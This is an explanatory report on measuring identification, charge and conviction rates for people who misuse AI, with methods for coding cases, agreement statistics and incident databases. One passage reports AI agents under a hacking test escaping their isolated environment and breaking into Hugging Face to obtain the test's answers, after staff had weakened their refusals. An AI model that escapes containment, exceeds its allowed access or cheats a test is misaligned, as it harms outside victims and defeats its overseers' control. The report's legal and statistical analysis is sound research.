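# How often people who misuse AI are identified, charged and convicted: what public records can show

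## What counts as AI misuse, a perpetrator and an outcome

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause or attempt harm. Fraudsters clone the voice of a relative or a company executive to get money from victims, other people make fake sexual images of someone they know, and hackers use AI tools to break into computer systems. Journalists, AI companies and courts have documented thousands of such episodes, but there is far less information on how they ended. In what share of these episodes did anyone hold the person responsible to account, and was it a court, a regulator, or only the company that closed the account?

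*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the records of three public databases of AI-related harm and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It placed 3,828 of these, or 43 per cent, under malicious actors and misuse. A language model did most of the sorting and the category follows the type of harm, so the figure is only a rough guide to the number of documented episodes. Official statistics do not offer a better one. In *AI crime*, an article for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, the criminologist Marie-Helen Maras (2026) wrote that no standardised collection of data on AI crime exists worldwide, and that this also leaves a gap in what researchers know about offenders.

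The answer matters because many people who discuss AI crime assume that its human users are accountable. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September 2026 that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes. Patel did not want to punish people who built something lawful that a criminal then altered and spread. This division of blame may well be fair, but it leaves only the criminal user accountable for the harm. If investigators seldom find that user, usually nobody is held accountable.

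### Episodes and perpetrators

A misuse episode is one event, or one connected campaign, in which a person deliberately used an AI system to cause or attempt harm. A voice-clone fraud that a bank stopped in time is therefore an episode, even though some databases record only harm that happened.

The definition above counts a connected campaign as one episode, so the total depends on which acts are treated as connected. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged two men with using AI to make and distribute sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people, without those people's consent. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers both men in a single entry, *Two Men Arrested for Creating and Distributing AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2026). The AI Incident Database, another public collection, gives each man his own entry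 because the two did not appear to be connected and the complaints describe distinct conduct. Separate entries are correct under the definition used here. Prosecutors allege that one of the men published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, which also counts as one episode. The drawback of this method is that a year-long campaign counts the same as a single fake picture. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when an incident ends and how to count harm spread over many people among the field's unsolved questions.

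A documented case is a misuse episode that at least one public source describes. Many episodes are never documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm can keep victims of AI-enabled fraud or abuse from reporting it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that databases built on news reports hold only a fraction of all AI harms and are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events covered in English. Percentages of documented cases therefore can't be treated as percentages of all misuse.

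The perpetrator is the human who carried out or directed the misuse. An episode may have several perpetrators, such as an organiser and the people who ran the scam calls, so the rate per episode can differ from the rate per person. Perpetrator and AI developer are separate roles, although one person can hold both.

This last distinction is easy to miss in the existing data. Allmendinger and colleagues use the term "AI actor" for an organisation that provided or deployed the system, and they found none named in 1,706 of their 3,828 misuse incidents. The offenders in those incidents may still be known, since the police may know who made a deepfake even when nobody has recorded which company's model produced it. The AI Incident Database also blurs the distinction in one incident in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, where it lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

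### Where misuse ends

Not all harm involving AI has a perpetrator in this sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides AI risks into four overlapping areas, partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. This scheme suits this report's question fairly well, since criminal courts also consider intent, and misuse is the only area in which the intent belongs to a human user.

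The part of their definition that depends on the developer's wishes does not carry over. Maras describes Xanthorox, a language model purportedly built for cybercrime and hosted on private servers that its developer controls. Using such a model to attack a company is still misuse, even though the developer intended it to be used that way.

This report does not count malfunctions, negligence or lies about AI as misuse. In a malfunction, no user sets out to cause the harm, as when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, an example used by Allmendinger and colleagues. A company that carelessly releases or tests a risky system may owe damages or a fine, but it did not use the system to hurt anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus* covers the former chief executive of the shopping company Nate, whom US prosecutors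 accused of telling investors that AI completed purchases when people were secretly doing much of the work. Lawyers class this as AI-related crime, but the alleged fraud was overstating the company's use of AI, and no AI system was used to cause the harm.

The hardest boundary case so far dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in what was meant to be an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. California's attorney general later said the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents (programs that act with little human direction) and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident fits a category that Maras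 had described in January as still to come, "crimes by the machine".

A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges, but this incident is not counted as misuse because no person used the agents to harm Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) points out that nobody at OpenAI directed or even suggested that the agents attack outside victims. Staff had, however, set the models a hacking test and weakened their tendency to refuse such tasks.

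Lawyers disagree about whether the missing intent also rules out a crime. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes knowing or intentional access without authorisation, and prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the companies' conduct intentional. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was harsher, telling a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", the published accounts would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The comparison shows how serious the acts were, but it assumes that a human meant to commit them, which is the point in dispute. The attorney Elimu Kajunju's argument seems better for future cases. Kajunju told CyberScoop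 that after a second, third or fourth such hack, a company can no longer say it did not know its agents could behave like that. Even so, knowing that an agent might attack someone is closer to recklessness than to deliberately sending it to attack.

Civil liability depends less on intent, and two civil suits against OpenAI are under way in California. A legal nonprofit sued in September 2026 under the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a provision, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The attorney general sued in November, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit completely without merit. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging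 Face hack*, reported that OpenAI responded to the state by saying it was being singled out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Neither suit is a criminal charge, and if OpenAI loses, it will be liable as a developer. Counting the breach as misuse would add a case in which no user could be tried, and might later mean recording a company's penalty as the outcome. The breach would count as misuse if evidence showed that an employee had directed the agents at Hugging Face.

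### The possible outcomes

Seven outcomes matter for the question, and different bodies decide them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | An investigating body knows which specific person was behind the episode, whether or not the public does | Police, a regulator or a company's investigators |
| Named | The person's identity is public | Police, prosecutors, courts or journalists |
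| Referred | A company has reported a user or case to the police or another authority | The AI company or an online platform |
| Banned | A company has withdrawn access to its service | The same companies |
| Charged | A prosecuting authority has made a formal criminal accusation | Prosecutors |
| Convicted | A court has found the person guilty, including after a guilty plea | A criminal court |
| Sanctioned | The person has received a penalty other than a conviction, such as a fine from a regulator, a civil judgment, professional discipline or an asset freeze | Regulators, civil courts, professional bodies or governments |

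Each episode needs a separate yes, no or unknown for every outcome, from a ban to a conviction, because the most serious outcome does not show which others occurred. A juvenile court may convict a fifteen-year-old for making deepfakes of classmates and keep the name secret permanently. Prosecutors may charge a foreign intelligence officer by name, knowing that the officer's government will never extradite him or her. A company may ban an account within hours and never learn who owned it. Criminal and civil proceedings can also run at the same time, as in the Nate case, where the US securities regulator brought civil charges against the man who faced criminal charges.

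The table leaves out arrest because what an arrest shows varies. Maras mentions Operation Cumberland, a 2025 action across 19 countries in which police identified and arrested many people linked to a platform for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Such arrests are good evidence of identification, but evidence of a charge has to come from a prosecutor or a court.

Identification means different things for companies, police and the public. An AI company typically holds an email address, payment details and the network addresses from which someone logged in. Any of these may be false, stolen or shared, so the company can know a lot about an account without knowing who uses it. Police can compel several companies to hand over records, compare them, and seize the device. The public usually learns a name last, although journalists and victims sometimes work out who was responsible before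 the police do. Companies and governments often publish only an attribution, a judgement that links the episode to a person, group or state and may not name any individual.

For these reasons, the lack of a name in public sources is only weak evidence that investigators have not identified anyone. After the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, fake AI-generated images and videos of the victims spread on social media. The AI Incident Database attributes them only to bad-faith actors. That description would fit equally well if nobody had investigated or if the police had identified someone without saying so publicly.

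### From offence to verdict

A case usually begins with an offence that leaves no public record. The company that runs a commercial chatbot or image generator may have logs of the perpetrator's requests, but if the perpetrator ran a model on a private computer, there may be no record outside that machine.

Next, a company, a bank, an online platform or the victim may detect the misuse. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers screen requests and answers with automated classifiers and later review stored logs. Some harms escape these checks and become known only when the people affected report them. The records at this stage are mostly internal, such as a flagged conversation or a closed account. Some companies publish a selection of cases in threat reports, which describe the misuse they detected and how they responded.

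Then somebody has to report the episode to an authority. A victim's complaint produces a police crime record, and a company's referral produces a file at whichever agency receives it. Neither is normally public, and the new legal duties to report AI incidents do little to change that. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's rules require companies to report certain serious incidents to authorities but do not require anyone to pool or publish the reports, and the Californian rules cover only a few leading developers and the gravest events. A journalist may also cover the episode at this point, and an incident database can then add it from the news. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date listed in a database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was 485 days or more. Those figures cover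 all kinds of AI incidents, not just misuse.

Investigation is the least visible step. Police and regulators generally keep their files closed, and many cases end at this stage without any announcement. A charge produces a document that names the accused and describes the alleged conduct, and US courts usually make it public once any seal is lifted. In the deepfake case above, the alleged conduct began in May 2025, and prosecutors unsealed the complaint on 20 May 2026. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 19 May 2025, near the start of the alleged conduct, but its description draws on the prosecutors' allegations. Its entry on the Air India fakes describes only their spread online and identifies no suspect.

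The last record comes from the court, which may convict after a trial or a guilty plea, acquit, or dismiss the case. A higher court may overturn a conviction on appeal. Until a court convicts, the person charged is only an alleged perpetrator.

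## How identification, charge and conviction rates are calculated

To turn these records into a rate, a researcher has to decide which episodes to count, which outcome to look for and how long to wait for it. The same cases can give a conviction rate of 12.5 per cent or 83.3 per cent depending on these decisions, so it is best to make them before counting.

### Framing the question

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a fixed form for questions about AI harm, modelled on one doctors use for clinical questions. They call it SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Researchers using it would count the harmful events in a given period among subjects with a certain opportunity to come to harm. In the main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is the user wanting help with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The risk event is the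 chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

SORT was designed to count harms, but with a few changes it can also count outcomes. The subject becomes a documented misuse episode, and the risk event becomes an outcome, such as a conviction. The opportunity is the condition that an episode must meet before it counts, for example that police had identified a suspect. The timeframe needs two parts, the period in which the episodes began and a follow-up period that is the same length for every episode. An example question might be: among documented misuse episodes that began in 2024, in how many did a court convict at least one perpetrator within 24 months?

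This use of SORT avoids one difficulty that Mengesha and colleagues ran into. They wanted to compare harm with exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. They often could not estimate exposure for deliberate harm, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failures go unreported, so they left cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams unclassified. A conviction rate requires a count of episodes, which is easier to get than a count of everyone a scammer tried to reach. That count will still miss most failed attempts.

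### The coding sheet

A coder is a person who reads the sources and enters what they show in a fixed form. One sheet per episode is enough, with these fields:

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Episode | A number, the type of misuse and a one-line description |
| Dates | When the conduct began and, separately, when a public source first described it |
| Place | Where the perpetrator acted, where the victims were, and whether the conduct was a crime in either place at the time |
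| Identified, named, referred, banned, charged, convicted, sanctioned | For each of the seven: yes, no or unknown, with a date and a source |
| Other ending | Acquittal, dismissal, death of the suspect, suspect too young to prosecute, expired time limit, none or unknown, with a date and a source |
| People | How many perpetrators the sources mention, and how many of them a court has convicted |
| Last check | The date on which the coder last looked for new information |

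The list of other endings draws on the 22 numbered outcomes that police in England and Wales choose from when they close a case. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* (2025), a technical annex from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, defines each one. Police give each crime only one outcome, but this sheet keeps a separate entry for each outcome.

The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) sensibly has separate fields for the date of an event and the date of the news report. But when the event date is unknown, its coders enter the report date in both fields, which makes the event look as if it became public on the day it happened. It is safer to record the event date as unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures and attacks involving AI agents, is a good model for handling sources because a human checks each candidate entry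 against the web page and a word-for-word quotation.

The most important rule is to distinguish "no" from "unknown". "No" means that a source shows the outcome had not happened by a stated date. For one of the two men charged in New York in May 2026 over sexual deepfakes, for example, a coder would enter "yes" for charged and cite the complaint. The entry for convicted would be "no" as of the day the coder checked the court's docket and found the case still open, or "unknown" if the coder had only the news reports from May.

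Other projects handle missing information in different ways. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, gives it a separate code, "not available". Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to match incidents to their questions and instructed it to return "indeterminate" rather than "false" when the answer was uncertain. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the coders imagined the worst case when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed. That may be defensible in a study of what AI could do to people, but for legal outcomes it would mean recording a verdict without evidence of one.

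Suppose a researcher has 200 episodes. Prosecutors brought charges in 40, sources rule out a charge in 130, and the other 30 are unknown. Counting the unknown cases as "no" gives a charge rate of 20 per cent. If prosecutors had charged someone in all 30, the rate would be 35 per cent. Leaving the 30 out gives 40 of 170, or 23.5 per cent, which is right only if the unknown cases led to charges as often as the rest. They probably didn't, since prosecutors often publicise charges and seldom announce a decision not to bring them. The true rate may therefore be close to 20 per cent. But that is an assumption, and it belongs in the analysis, where readers can see it and change it. If a coder enters the unknown cases as "no" in the data, readers can't distinguish them from cases where sources rule out a charge.

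An entry marked "unknown" can also be filled in later, which is why the sheet has its last field. Researchers who keep a database of cyber operations wrote in Lawfare that they often recheck old incidents for new information, such as who was behind them.

### Checking the coders against each other

Two people should code at least a sample of the episodes separately, because sources are often vague. A news report that someone "faces charges" may mean that prosecutors have filed them or only that police have made an arrest.

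The simplest check is the percentage of episodes on which the coders agree, but this is misleading when most answers are the same. If each coder enters "yes" for charged in a fifth of episodes and "no" in the rest, they will agree on 68 per cent of them even if both scatter their answers at random (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

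A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each coder finds charges in 40 of the 200 episodes, and 34 of those episodes are the same, the coders agree on 34 "yes" answers and 154 "no" answers, or 94 per cent of episodes. The agreement expected by chance is 68 per cent, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.81. In practice "unknown" would be a third possible answer, but the same principle applies.

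Kappa is much less useful for rare outcomes. If two coders each find a regulator's sanction in two of 200 episodes, but not in any of the same ones, they agree on 98 per cent of episodes and kappa is slightly below zero. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, had the same problem with a category that hardly varied, and reported the result for that category separately. Sanctions for AI misuse may well be this rare, so publishing both coders' answers in full would be better than publishing only kappa.

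Coders can also have a high kappa but disagree about what to count. In *Agents of Chaos*, one coder found 280 attacks and the other found 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists, and the agreement figures cover only attacks that both coders found. It is also hard to judge whether an incident fits the question being studied. When Mengesha and colleagues had several people decide this, the average kappa between them was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. In a study of misuse, such disagreements would change the denominator of the rate.

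The second coder must not see the first one's answers. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives no agreement statistics because its second reviewer could see the existing labels while going through all 487 records. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people separately coded a random 150 of its 1,331 AI incidents involving children before discussing any of them. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that still works when a coder has skipped some items. (An item marked "unknown" isn't skipped, because the coder looked and found nothing.) The usual minimum for alpha is 0.80, and the paper treats findings as provisional if they rest on a less reliable field.

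Studies should report agreement between coders for each outcome, because some facts are harder to establish than others. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, coders reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 in one run on which organisation had deployed the system.

### Episodes, victims or people

The choice of unit matters most when one person commits many offences. The criminal group LockBit had partners, called affiliates, who used its ransomware to lock victims' files until they paid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites figures of more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly 13 victims per affiliate. It also lists two convicted affiliates who had each carried out at least 12 attacks. Their two convictions would count as at least 24 solved cases if the unit were attacks rather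 than people.

Victims are a poor unit for counting AI misuse because nobody knows how many there are. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of people harmed in 21 database entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025, and got a range of 23 to 970,166.

A rate per perpetrator seems more natural than a rate per episode, because courts convict people, but calculating it requires knowing how many people were behind the unsolved episodes. Suppose that police have identified suspects in 60 of the 200 episodes, that these 60 involve 90 people, and that courts have convicted 30 of them. The other 140 episodes involve an unknown number of people. If each involved one person who took part in no other episode, there would be 230 perpetrators in total and the conviction rate would be 13 per cent. If each involved five such people, there would be 790 perpetrators and the rate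 would be 3.8 per cent. The true number could also be far lower than 230, because one gang, or some of the 90 known suspects, may be behind dozens of the unsolved episodes. The data support only a rate for identified people, which is 30 of 90, or 33 per cent, and leaves out every perpetrator whom police have not identified.

The episode is therefore the most workable unit. An episode counts as a conviction once a court has convicted at least one perpetrator, even if the organiser is still free. This rule is generous, so the coding sheet also records the number of people.

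### One set of cases, several conviction rates

In this hypothetical example, the coders have now resolved every "unknown" in the 200 episodes. Police identified a suspect in 60 episodes, and prosecutors brought charges in 40. Of the 40 charged cases, 25 ended in conviction, 5 ended in acquittal or dismissal, and 10 are still pending.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
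| Identified, among all episodes | 60 / 200 | 30.0% | 24.1–36.7% |
| Charged, among all episodes | 40 / 200 | 20.0% | 15.0–26.1% |
| Convicted, among all episodes | 25 / 200 | 12.5% | 8.6–17.8% |
| Convicted, among episodes with an identified suspect | 25 / 60 | 41.7% | 30.1–54.3% |
| Convicted, among charged episodes | 25 / 40 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| Convicted, among decided episodes | 25 / 30 | 83.3% | 66.4–92.7% |

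In SORT terms, the four conviction rates differ only in the opportunity. All four are correct, but only the 12.5 per cent rate bears on how often misuse leads to a conviction. The 83.3 per cent rate mostly reflects how well prosecutors choose and prove their cases. A prosecutor who takes only the easiest cases to court can raise that rate while the share of episodes that end in a conviction falls.

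The conviction rate for rape in England and Wales has been calculated in two ways. *The Stern Review* (2010), an inquiry into how the authorities there handle rape complaints, found that almost everyone in the field knew and used a rate of 6 per cent, which was the share of rapes recorded by police that ended in a conviction for rape. For other crimes, the review noted, "conviction rate" usually means the share of cases brought to court that end in a conviction. By that measure, the rate for rape was 58 per cent. The review said people had confused the conviction rate with attrition, the loss of cases between report and verdict. Even the 6 per cent figure left out most rapes, because only about 11 per cent of victims tell the police.

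The justice ministry later identified four different measures that were all called conviction rates, according to Full Fact's *Rape conviction rates* (2011). It decided to call the 6 per cent figure a "conviction to crime ratio". It also stopped using "rate" for convictions in a year divided by prosecutions in the same year, because a true rate follows the same cases from start to finish, and the people convicted in one year are not always those prosecuted in it.

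The ministry also proposed separating convictions for the offence originally prosecuted from convictions for any offence. Counting convictions for any offence is better for AI misuse because few criminal laws mention AI, so a prosecutor may charge a voice-clone scam as ordinary fraud, or a deepfake as harassment. Police and prosecutors also change the offence in conventional cases. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that 12.6 per cent of charges for crimes with a direct victim were for a different offence from the one the police had recorded. The coder should therefore enter "yes" for any charge arising from the episode.

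Some collections of cases can't be used to fill every row of the table. Hutchings and Collier (2019), in *Inside out*, studied 736 British cybercrime cases from news reports and police announcements. Of these, 522 had ended in a guilty plea, guilty verdict or sentence, 34 had ended in an acquittal or dropped charges, and 180 were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. The 522 convictions are 71 per cent of all cases and 94 per cent of decided ones. Neither figure shows how often British cybercrime leads to a conviction, because the database includes a case only after an arrest, charge or prosecution, which makes its identification rate 100 per cent by design.

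### Chance error

The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent interval to allow for chance. Even if every episode had the same probability of conviction, one set of 200 might contain 20 convictions and another 30. If an interval were calculated for each of many such sets, about 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the true probability.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, extends the same distance above and below the observed rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it often contains the true rate less frequently than its stated confidence level. When the true rate is 0.5 per cent, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains it 94.5 per cent of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2 per cent of the time with 592. When there are no convictions, for example 0 out of 20, the interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly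 implies that conviction is impossible.

For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative. For samples above 40 they prefer a simpler formula, but note that the results are very similar. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits of the Wilson interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

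The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 25 convictions in 200 episodes is about 8.6 to 17.8 per cent. For 0 convictions in 20 episodes it is 0 to 16.1 per cent, so reporting only a rate of 0 per cent would overstate what 20 cases can show.

The interval covers only chance error. It does not widen if coders misread their sources, or if solved cases are more likely than unsolved ones to get into the collection. The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. When one police operation leads to convictions in ten episodes, those ten provide less information than ten separate investigations would, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

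### Cases that have not had time to finish

Criminal cases take months or years, so recent episodes nearly always show lower conviction rates than older ones. Statisticians call this problem censoring, meaning that observation stops before the outcome is clear. Suppose that 100 episodes from 2024 led to 10 convictions within 24 months, and that 100 episodes from 2026 have led to 1 conviction in their first six months. The combined rate is 11 of 200, or 5.5 per cent, but the rate for the 2024 episodes, the only group with two full years of follow-up, is 10 per cent. The combined rate depends on how many recent episodes are included, and it will fall further if AI misuse grows quickly.

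These numbers also do not show that the courts became less effective between 2024 and 2026. Finding out would require comparing both groups after the same amount of time. If the 2024 group also had only one conviction after six months, nothing has changed so far.

Published charge rates can rise substantially as investigations continue. For rapes recorded in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, the Home Office first published a charge rate of 2.8 per cent. A year later, the figure for the same crimes was 5.2 per cent. For all sexual offences, it rose from 4.2 to 7.4 per cent over the same period. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, it has risen from 58.2 to 77.6 per cent. Among cases that led to a charge in the latest year, the median time to charge was 438 days for rape and 27 days for theft. A six-month follow-up would therefore capture most of the thefts that end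 in a charge but miss most of the rapes that do. Hacking cases that need evidence from several countries are probably among the slower ones.

The Home Office can present its figures in two ways. The first, used here, follows the crimes recorded in a given year and updates their outcomes. The second counts every investigation that police closed in a year, whenever the crime took place, and divides by the number of crimes recorded that year. The second method is quicker and covers police work more fully, but it can produce rates above 100 per cent. For fraud, a major form of AI misuse, the Home Office cannot link individual outcomes to offences, so it cannot follow the same cases over time.

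### Endings that rule out a conviction

A pending case may still end in a conviction unless the suspect dies or a court permanently dismisses the case. Statisticians call these two outcomes competing events because they rule out a conviction. When police close a file because they have no suspect, that is not a competing event, since new evidence can reopen it.

Cumulative incidence is the probability that a case has ended in a particular way by a particular time, allowing for the chance that it ends another way first. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, describes how to calculate it in two steps. The researcher works out the share of cases that have not yet ended at each point in time, and then how likely those cases are to reach the ending of interest.

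This example uses the 40 charged episodes, with some invented timing. In the first year after the charge, courts convict in 10 episodes and acquit or dismiss in 5. Another 5 are still open, but their follow-up ends there because prosecutors brought those charges only a year ago. The other 20 are followed through a second year, in which courts convict in 15 and 5 remain open.

After one year, 10 of the 40 cases had ended in conviction, a cumulative incidence of 25 per cent, and 25 cases, or 62.5 per cent, were undecided. Researchers could follow 20 of the undecided cases further, and 75 per cent of those ended in conviction. Applying that rate to all the undecided cases adds 46.9 percentage points (62.5 × 0.75), which brings the cumulative incidence of conviction within two years to 71.9 per cent. The same method gives 12.5 per cent for acquittal or dismissal and leaves 15.6 per cent undecided.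 The 71.9 per cent lies between the two simple rates for charged cases, which are 62.5 per cent if every pending case is counted as a failure and 83.3 per cent if pending cases are excluded.

A common mistake is to use the Kaplan–Meier method, standard in medical survival studies, and treat the 5 acquittals and dismissals as if their follow-up had stopped. In this example, that gives 81.3 per cent. This wrongly assumes that courts would have gone on to convict those defendants at the same rate as the others. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have read such figures as the probability in an ideal world where the competing outcomes do not exist.

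Cumulative incidence still assumes that the reason a case drops out of view is unrelated to how it will end. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) call this noninformative censoring in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. The assumption is reasonable when the outcome is missing only because the charge is recent, provided that courts have not changed much in the meantime. It is doubtful when journalists stopped covering the case, because a dropped charge gets less coverage than a prison sentence. The 180 unfinished cases in Hutchings and Collier's data include both kinds. A coding sheet can separate them by using one entry for "no, still pending" on a given date and another for "unknown".

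### Acts that prosecutors cannot charge

Some misuse is lawful where the perpetrator acts, for example where no law yet covers sexual deepfakes of adults. Other misuse is carried out by a state, whose courts will not try the people involved. The conviction rate depends on whether the denominator includes these episodes. Suppose that 20 of the 200 episodes were lawful and 30 were state operations, with no convictions in either group. The conviction rate is 12.5 per cent with all episodes included, 13.9 per cent without the lawful acts, and 16.7 per cent without either group.

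The argument for leaving out lawful acts is that no prosecutor could have done anything about them, so counting them as failures would blame the police for a gap in the law. Police in England and Wales do something similar when they find that no crime took place. They cancel the record, which removes it from the count. The argument for including lawful acts is that the victim suffered the same harm and nobody answered for it. Leaving them out would also let a country improve its conviction rate by never making deepfakes a crime.

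The arguments for and against including lawful acts in the denominator are both sound, but they apply to different questions. Lawful acts belong in a rate that measures how often people are held accountable for AI misuse, but not in one that measures how well police and prosecutors do their job. The two rates can differ greatly for deepfakes, so a careful study would publish both.

Leaving out state operations is harder to justify, because they are still crimes in the victim's country and prosecutors there can charge suspects in their absence. The argument for leaving them out is that a government that ordered a hack will not hand over its hackers, so a trial is very unlikely however good the evidence. In British police statistics, which again offer a guide, a crime stays in the count when police know who committed it but cannot prosecute because the suspect is too ill or below the age of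 criminal responsibility.

EuRepoC codes criminal proceedings as only one of several types of response to a cyber incident. The European Union can also penalise people behind cyberattacks by freezing their assets or banning them from travelling. The German research institute SWP points out that the EU must first establish who was responsible, because the people it sanctions can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Leaving state operations out of the denominator of a sanctions rate would exclude many of the cases in which governments use these measures.

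To remove state operations from the count, a coder has to decide which episodes were state operations, often relying on the attribution of a company or government that has published only part of its reasons. If a criminal gang were wrongly labelled as state hackers, it would drop out of the count and the conviction rate would rise. It is safer to keep episodes attributed to states in the count and mark them, so that others can repeat the calculation without them.

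A cross-border episode should count as chargeable if the conduct was a crime where the victim lives, even if it was lawful in the perpetrator's country, because prosecutors in the victim's country may have jurisdiction. The coder should apply the law in force on the day of the act, since a deepfake law passed a year later will not normally apply to it.

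## What incident databases record about perpetrators

Incident databases are an obvious starting point for a coding sheet because they already hold thousands of cases with dates and sources. However, none of the field lists described below includes arrests, charges, verdicts or account bans. Researchers have to look for that information in the news articles behind each entry, which may contain it.

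Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) write a short record of each event from news articles that people submit through a web form. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) also relies on news reports but groups them automatically. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository is crowdsourced. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the AIID and adds risk categories and severity scores, so it has the same gaps.

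The sizes of these collections are hard to compare. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 attached reports. Incident numbers on the database's *Malicious actors* page now go up to 1394, which overstates the number of incidents because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. In September 2024 the AIAAIC repository had 622 entries for 2023 and 2024 alone. AIM counts hazards (potential dangers) as well as incidents, so its totals include events in which nobody was harmed. The merged total of 9,001 from Allmendinger and colleagues is still the best guide to the overall number.

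### The fields of the AI Incident Database

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out what the database's editors should enter. Each incident has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and an optional editor's note. Four more fields record the developer, the deployer, the people or institutions harmed, and the AI systems involved. The description should include any immediate response, which would cover an arrest in the same week but probably not a trial two years later. Editors may put later developments in the note, but they do not have to.

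The table compares this record with the seven outcomes on the coding sheet.

| Outcome | Where the AIID might show it | What a coder still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Deployer field | Whether the tag refers to a known person or to a group such as "scammers" |
| Named | Deployer field, title or description | Whether the person is a suspect or a convicted offender |
| Referred | Attached reports | Whether the company reported the user or only closed the account |
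| Banned | Description or attached reports | Which accounts the company closed, and when |
| Charged | Description, editor's note or attached reports | Whether "arrested" also means charged |
| Convicted | Editor's note or attached reports | Whether the case is still open or nobody has updated the entry |
| Sanctioned | Editor's note, attached reports or a tagged response | Whether the penalty fell on the perpetrator or on an AI company |

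Incident 1365 in the AI Incident Database includes an outcome that is hard to find. SentinelLabs reported that unknown operators had used a program called AkiraBot, together with OpenAI's models, to post spam on at least 80,000 websites. The database's summary adds that OpenAI disabled the API key that gave the program access to its models. On the coding sheet, this incident would be a "yes" for banned and "unknown" for identified. Filtering the database by its fields would show that the operators are unknown, but would miss the ban because it appears only in the summary.

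The attached articles are the most useful part of the AIID for this purpose. Editors keep the full text, and under the guide they add articles about later lawsuits or regulators' decisions to the existing incident instead of creating a new one, so an article about a sentencing should appear with the first reports of the crime if somebody submits it. But one prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A record that does not mention a trial should therefore be coded "unknown" rather than "no".

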